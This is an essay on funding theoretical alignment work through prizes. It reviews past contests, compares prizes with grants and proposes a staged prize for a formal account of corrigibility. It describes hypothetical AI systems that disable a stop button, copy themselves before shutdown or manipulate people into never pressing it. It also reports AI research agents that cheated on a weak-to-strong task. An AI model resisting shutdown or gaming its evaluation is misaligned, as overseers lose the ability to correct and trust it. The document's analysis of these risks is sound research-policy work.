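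Within months of Garrabrant winning the AI Alignment Prize for his classification, David Manheim had worked with him to turn it into a more formal paper, which Manheim entered in the second round.

Alexander Turner wanted to stop an AI system from causing harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. He first suggested penalising the system for any change not on a whitelist. Abram Demski, another researcher, commented that the most serious flaw seemed to be "clinginess", meaning that the system might also stop other people from changing things. Turner responded in a second post, and the two posts together won $2,500 in the third round. In the fourth round he won $7,500 for a different method, which penalises a system for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. CHAI (2019), a research centre where he had interned, reported this award.

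A single contest at the end of 2018 would have rewarded only Turner's final method. By holding several rounds, the organisers also paid him for the earlier steps while he was still working on the problem. But Demski received nothing for his comment; the prize he shared in the fourth round was for other work.

A winner of one of ARC's retroactive prizes tried to correct such an omission by asking ARC to give a quarter of the prize to Scott Viteri. The winner estimated that they would have been only half as likely to think of their proposal without an earlier comment by Viteri. A quarter is Viteri's Shapley value, which averages what his comment adds if it comes first (nothing) and if it comes second (half the value of the result). The winner believed that ARC had made the transfer, and Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own. ARC could hardly have calculated Viteri's share without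 the winner's estimate of how much the comment had helped.

There is less evidence that anyone built on the winning ELK proposals. Some contestants published theirs after the contest, including Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022) in *ELK contest submission*. Another contestant expanded his proposal in *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* and tried to answer the counterexample from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC moved on to a different question: how to make reasonable estimates by assuming that quantities are independent unless they have a known connection. ARC described this as central to its approach to ELK, but there is no public sign that the idea came from a contest entry. The contest may still have saved ARC time by giving it more evidence that a simple trick would not solve the problem.

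Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, won a prize in the corrigibility contest for a proposal to train AI agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. In 2024 he and four new collaborators tested a version of it on simple agents moving around small grids, and the agents mostly learned to behave as intended. Like Turner, Thornley was continuing his own work. It is too early to know whether the papers that Harms rewarded in 2026 will also lead to further work.

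Most of these examples come from comments by winners, who are more likely than other entrants to say that a prize helped. Nobody seems to have checked systematically which winning entries later researchers used. In early 2019, Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the AI Alignment Prize within a month, but a reader who later searched his posts found no such write-up.

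## Designing a prize for a hard theoretical alignment question

Most people who work on alignment theory live on salaries and grants. A sponsor with $1 million to spend on a theoretical question should therefore first decide whether a prize would bring more progress than paying researchers directly.

### When a prize works better than a grant

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts. According to Gallini and Scotchmer's *Intellectual Property* (2002), it was the first paper to formally analyze how the choice should depend on what the sponsor and the researchers each know. If a sponsor knows what a result is worth and who could produce it most cheaply, it can hire that person. A prize is more useful when the sponsor can describe the goal but doesn't know who is likely to reach it, because researchers can judge their own ideas and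 decide whether to try.

*Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) gives the example of a prize that France offered in 1795 for a way to preserve food for its army and navy. Nicolas Appert, who preserved food by heating it in bottles, won the prize in 1810 on condition that he publish the technique. The need was obvious, but nobody knew what the solution would look like.

A prize doesn't guarantee that the best person enters. Suppose it is worth $100, and one researcher could do the work for $60 and another for $70. If both enter, each has an even chance of winning, worth $50, which is less than either would spend. Only one will enter, and Maurer and Scotchmer point out that it may be the one with higher costs. The prize must also compensate for the risk of failure, so if one attempt in five succeeds, it must be at least five times the cost of an attempt.

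With a grant, researchers get the money first, so it may seem odd that they do the work at all. Maurer and Scotchmer's explanation is that a funder can refuse further grants to people who don't deliver. Suppose a researcher has *λ* good ideas a year, each grant pays *ρ*, the work costs *c*, and *r* is the annual interest rate. Doing the work is better than pocketing the money when

*c* ≤ *ρ* × *λ*/(*λ* + *r*).

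With grants of $120,000 and interest at 10 percent, someone who has an idea every two years will do work that costs up to $100,000, but the limit falls to $40,000 for someone who has an idea every 20 years. Grants therefore suit productive people who plan to stay in the field. An outsider with one good idea has no future grants to lose, and a prize lets that person compete without first earning a funder's trust.

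Grants also have an advantage when nobody knows which approach will work. If four independent approaches each have a 20 percent chance of success, trying all four gives a 59 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A funder can pay four teams to try one each, whereas teams competing for a prize may all choose the most popular one. The funder can also move money as evidence comes in. After a Soviet design for nuclear fusion reactors did well in trials in the 1960s, other countries had built or begun at least 17 reactors of that type by 1972. Maurer and Scotchmer think private competitors might have suppressed such results to protect their lead.

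The largest body of evidence on inducement prizes comes from farming. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied a century of contests run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England, in which 15,032 inventions competed for 1,986 awards. Prizes attracted more entries and raised the number of patents in the same category. The effects also appeared between 1856 and 1872, when the categories followed a fixed three-year rotation, which suggests they did not arise just because the society chose categories that were already growing fast.

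Medals had a larger effect than cash. The average cash award covered only about a third of the price of a single winning machine, but a medal was good advertising. An alignment prize could also attract people through prestige, but its winners would have no machines to sell afterwards. *Prestige and Profit* offers contrary evidence from another British society, finding that inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out patents and ignored the prizes of the Royal Society of Arts. An alignment theorist can't easily patent a theorem, but may have the alternative of a well-paid job at an AI company.

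Sponsors can combine a fixed payment with a prize. Gallini and Scotchmer argue that this is usually the best contract when a sponsor must both select the right people and get them to work fast enough.

### The money now going to grants

Funders of alignment research mostly choose grants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with £27 million from governments, charities and companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the average grant is at most £450,000. The funded projects are in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. One, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems.

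OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company wants to support conceptual approaches outside the leading AI laboratories. AISI promised another round for summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme that year unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who can't count on future rounds have less reason to deliver on their current grants, at least in Maurer and Scotchmer's model.

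One nonprofit, Resolution, has received much more. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in basic funding for rigorous alignment research and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Its chief executive called the grant its biggest yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). By contrast, the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $75,000 for the earlier AI Alignment Awards contest on making AI systems accept shutdown, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*.

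A $1 million prize would therefore add little to the field's total funding, but it could reach people whom no funder has selected. It could also pay grant-funded researchers to publish a partial result that they would otherwise save for a later paper.

### What is different about alignment theory

Alignment researchers often disagree about what the problem is. With corrigibility, for example, one researcher may want an AI system that doesn't resist when people press a stop button. Another may also want it to warn people if the button is broken. A third may worry that the system could talk people out of pressing the button, and may find a proof that satisfies the first researcher worthless.

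Wrong answers can also look right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Handing these tasks to AI agents, they argue, could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments of whether an AI system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Human researchers also make errors that nobody notices. A flawed method for sorting parcels puts them in the wrong order, but a flawed account of corrigibility may seem to work until an AI system is powerful enough to resist correction.

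Negative results are therefore especially valuable. A proof that a popular approach must fail could stop a company from relying on that approach. Resolution includes evidence of why alignment is hard among the aims of its grant. A prize that paid only for solutions would give nobody a reason to look for this evidence, and teams that found it would have a reason to withhold it so that their rivals kept working on an approach that can't succeed.

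Finally, some findings may be unsafe to publish. A refutation might explain exactly how an AI system could pass every shutdown test in training and resist shutdown later. Developers could use this to improve their tests, but someone else could use it to build such a system.

### Four steps towards a formal account of corrigibility

Suppose an AI system earns 10 points for finishing a task and always does whatever earns the most points. If it gets no points for being shut down, it does better by disabling the stop button. If shutdown earns 11 points, the system does better by getting itself shut down. At exactly 10 points, it has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to spend effort repairing it. So no fixed reward for shutdown produces a system that both leaves the button alone and keeps it working.

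This argument rules out only a small class of approaches. A formal account of corrigibility would need an exact definition and a method that provably satisfies it. The sponsor could divide that goal into four steps with relative difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and pay for each step in proportion to its difficulty. In the theory of step payments, this rule makes sharing worthwhile for any mix of teams. With a $1,000,000 purse, each unit of difficulty would earn about $83,000.

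| Step | Difficulty | Payment | What the winner must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An agreed statement | 1 | $83,000 | A formal definition that gives the right verdict on 20 published test cases and that researchers with rival views accept |
| 2. A refutation | 2 | $167,000 | A proof that a broad class of approaches, including at least three published proposals, can't satisfy the definition |
| 3. A solution under strong assumptions | 3 | $250,000 | A method that works if, for example, the AI system can't modify itself and knows exactly what its actions will do |
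| 4. Removal of the assumptions | 6 | $500,000 | A proof that this method, or another one, works without them |

The test cases give contestants a definite target in the first step. One case might be a system that obeys the stop button but first copies itself to another computer. A definition fails if it counts this system as corrigible. The sponsor has to write the cases before the contest. If the judges can't agree on the verdicts for most of them, the question isn't ready for a prize, and the sponsor could instead spend the first $83,000 on a grant for a few researchers to work on the definition.

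### How much to pay for the last step

The sponsor might want to increase the prize for the last step to keep people working on the hardest part. This could discourage sharing, depending on how strong the most capable team is.

Suppose that team has 40 percent of the contestants' total ability, and that all the contestants together would take an average of one month per unit of difficulty. The team has solved step 3 but not published it. Its rivals have the other 60 percent, so they solve step 3 at a rate of 0.6/3 = 0.2 a month. Keeping the solution private therefore costs the team an average of 0.2 × $250,000 = $50,000 a month.

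The team solves step 4 at a rate of 0.4/6 a month. If it does so while its rivals are stuck on step 3, it secures the last payment, which they would otherwise have had a 60 percent chance of winning. Its average gain each month is therefore 0.4/6 × 0.6, or 4 percent, of that payment.

| Payment for step 4 | Average monthly gain from keeping step 3 private | Average monthly loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
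| $500,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | Publish |
| $1,000,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | Publish |
| $1,250,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Either |
| $1,500,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | Keep private |

The first three payments in the table stay the same, so a last payment of $1,000,000 brings the total prize money to $1,500,000. A sponsor with only $1,000,000 can raise the last payment to about $714,000 by cutting the others in proportion.

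If an AI company enters with 90 percent of the total ability, the last payment can't go above about $556,000 before secrecy pays.

These payments won't support small teams. A team with 10 percent of the total ability would win $100,000 on average over the whole contest, but has a 66 percent chance of winning nothing. The sponsor or one of the grant funders could offer such teams six months' salary. Whoever pays should fund several teams with different approaches, since the prize won't lead teams to diversify.

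### Why the refutation needs an extra rule

The refutation doesn't fit the theory of step payments, because a team can find a solution without knowing which other approaches fail. A team that has proved the refutation can also gain by keeping it private while its rivals waste time.

Suppose the 40 percent team has a refutation, and half of its rivals' effort is going into approaches that the refutation rules out. If the team publishes, it has a 40 percent chance of winning step 3. If it keeps quiet, its effective competition is only 30 percent of the total ability, so its chance rises to 4/7, or 57 percent. Keeping quiet is then worth an extra $43,000 on average. If the team could still claim the $167,000 later, it might risk waiting.

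The sponsor can discourage this by announcing that it will stop paying for step 2 as soon as someone claims step 3. The team would then have a 43 percent chance of losing the $167,000, an average loss of about $71,000, so it should publish immediately.

### Publication

A team should publish its full result within two weeks of claiming a payment, under a licence that lets anyone build on it. The judges should also publish failed entries and explain why they rejected them, so that other teams don't repeat the same mistakes.

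Results that may be dangerous need a different procedure. A team could send them privately to three reviewers, including one who works on AI security. The reviewers would have 30 days to choose between full publication, publication with some details removed, and access only for teams that agree to keep the result secret. The team would receive the same payment in each case, so it would have no financial reason to play down or exaggerate the danger.

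The reviewers must make the decision themselves, because a team could use safety as an excuse to protect its lead. To prevent this, the sponsor could refuse to accept the team's claim for the next step until other qualified teams have had the result for at least as long as the review took. This would slow the contest, but otherwise the team with the most alarming result could work on the next step alone.

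### Judging

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* emphasises that errors in alignment research are correlated. Human researchers share biases, and AI agents share training data and methods. Suppose each of three judges has a 20 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw. All three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but may miss it 20 percent of the time if they rely on the same mistaken assumption. The panel should therefore include people who disagree about alignment, plus mathematicians from outside the field.

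The judges could pay half the money when they accept a result and the other half six months later, if nobody has found a fatal flaw by then. During those six months, the sponsor could offer $10,000 to the first person who finds one. Delaying the same share of every payment keeps the payments in proportion to one another.

Doubts about the judging matter more, because they reduce what an early payment is worth to a team. If the 40 percent team is sure that the judges will accept a correct solution to step 4, it should share a correct definition in step 1 only when it thinks the judges are more than 40 percent likely to accept it. The judges could show how they apply the rules by publishing decisions on a few practice entries before the contest.

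The judges must also be free to award no prize. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society offered a gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of corn. Its judges decided that no entry was good enough, kept the competition open and gave the medal the next year to an improved machine from Cyrus McCormick. If they had been required to choose a winner every year, they might have accepted a machine that didn't work well. Under the same rule, the judges in this contest might accept a definition that nobody trusts.

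### Entries made with AI

The same rules should apply to people and AI, with a named person responsible for each entry. Every entrant should submit a one-page summary and a $1,000 deposit. The Royal Agricultural Society charged non-members a fee and refunded it if their invention was new, even if it didn't work or didn't win a prize. This refund rule suits alignment theory better than refunding only correct entries, because a new idea that fails for an interesting reason may still be useful.

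For steps 3 and 4, the sponsor could require a proof in Lean once the definition is settled, but the cost is hard to predict. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution's AI agents took about a week to translate the proof of a major theorem in geometry into roughly 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of $135,000. That is more than half the payment for step 3. A proof about corrigibility might be far shorter, but if it weren't, the requirement would exclude a small team that has a good argument on paper and can't afford to formalize it. The judges could instead read the argument first and pay for the Lean version themselves if it looks promising.

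Lean can't check whether a definition captures what people mean by accepting correction, so the judges would have to read every serious entry for step 1, even if AI systems produce many of them. Limiting each person to two entries would help, and so would asking entrants to state which of the 20 test cases is hardest for their definition to handle.

### The reserve fund

The sponsor also needs money for work that doesn't fit the four steps, and could reserve $400,000 for it on top of the $1,000,000 purse.

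| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Useful results that aren't on the list, including refutations | $200,000 |
| Researchers whose earlier published work the winners used | $100,000 |
| Judges, Lean translations and rewards for finding flaws | $100,000 |

The first amount depends on how hard an unexpected step might be. If the strongest team has 40 percent of the ability and the other payments are proportional, the prize must pay at least 40 percent of the usual rate for an unlisted step before that team has reason to publish it. For a step as hard as step 3, that is $100,000. The reserve can cover two such payments, but a team will publish only if it expects the judges to pay.

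The sponsor could make this believable by promising to give away the full $200,000 by a certain date. Maurer and Scotchmer explain that such a promise can work even when no court could measure the quality of the entries, because a sponsor that has to give the money to somebody has no reason to choose anyone but the person who helped most. The sponsor may still choose badly if it receives little useful work, but it could reduce this risk by letting the judges carry up to half of the money into the next year.

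The last amount may be too small. The Royal Agricultural Society's trials cost about £2,000 a year in 1878, and its tractor trials alone cost nearly £5,000 in 1920. Brunt and colleagues report that costs were a major reason the society later held fewer competitions. If the sponsor needs several Lean translations as expensive as Resolution's, it will need a much larger reserve or a limit on proof length.

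### How the design could fail

The sponsor may misjudge how hard a step is. If step 3 turns out to have a difficulty of 9 instead of 3, its $250,000 prize pays about $28,000 per unit of difficulty, while step 4 still pays $83,000. The 40 percent team should publish step 3 only if it pays at least 40 percent as much per unit as step 4, or about $33,000, so the team will keep its solution private.

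With proportional payments, step 3 can be up to 2.5 times as hard as the sponsor thinks before this happens, if the estimate for step 4 is right. If the sponsor has raised the last payment to $1,000,000, step 3 can be only 25 percent harder than expected. The larger last payment therefore makes the design more sensitive to errors in the estimate for step 3. The sponsor can reduce this risk by asking several researchers for independent estimates, and by adding money to step 3 if everyone is still stuck after a year. The sponsor should say in advance how much it might add, because teams that expect a large increase may wait for it.

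A step can also prove irrelevant. The solution to step 3 might work only because the AI system can't modify itself, and give no insight into systems that can. The sponsor would have paid $250,000 for a dead end, and the contestants would have spent three months on it. They might spend longer trying to extend it because it was the official route. To make this less likely, the sponsor could require the winner of step 3 to show that the method still works when one of the assumptions is slightly weaker. It should also let teams skip to step 4 and collect both payments if nobody has claimed step 3.

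A mistake in the definition would be worse. Suppose teams have completed the first three steps when someone describes a system that satisfies the definition but manipulates people into never pressing the button. The sponsor has spent $500,000, and paying the other $500,000 would reward a proof of the wrong thing. The sponsor should stop the contest, let the winners keep their money and use the remainder to start again with a better definition. If it tried to recover the payments, future contestants would worry that they might have to return any early payment they won.

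The rules should say from the beginning that the judges can reject a definition, but only if a large majority agrees that it has failed. Otherwise the judges could keep rejecting definitions whenever a team was about to win the last $500,000.

### Which questions still need a prize for people

Two studies from 2026 suggest that AI can already do alignment research when a program can score the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak AI model helps train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two researchers scored 0.23 after seven days of work. Nine copies of Claude, sharing their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000.

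The best method didn't significantly improve one of Anthropic's production models, though the company tested only one method on it and scored the results in a simple way. Some of the agents also tried to cheat. On one set of mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the stronger model to choose that answer.

In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. They also collected 30 ideas for reducing seven of the ten from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

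The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best one, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. A large prize for human ideas would be hard to justify on a problem like this.

Chen and colleagues also found some evidence that sharing results helps AI agents do research. When they removed the forum where agents could read one another's results, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap to a perfect score on flattery, compared with 23.3 percent with the forum. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The agents also had no prizes to compete for and no reason to hide their work.

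The results may not apply to questions without a reliable score. Chen and colleagues give eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of the Alignment Research Center's contest, as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. They suggest people choose or build the tests while AI agents look for methods that pass them. In the corrigibility contest, people would write the test cases, argue about the definition and decide which assumptions are realistic. AI systems could look for counterexamples and, once the definition is exact, try to prove steps 3 and 4.

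The sponsor should consider how AI could change the difficulty of each step before it sets the payments. Suppose AI reduces the difficulty of steps 3 and 4 to 1 each but doesn't make the first two any easier. Proportional payments would then be $200,000, $400,000, $200,000 and $200,000. Under the original payments, step 4 would pay six times as much per unit of difficulty as step 1. A team with a good definition would do better to keep it private, have AI prove the rest and then claim all the payments at once. The sponsor could test how likely this is by writing a rough definition and having AI agents attempt the last two steps before it announces the prize.
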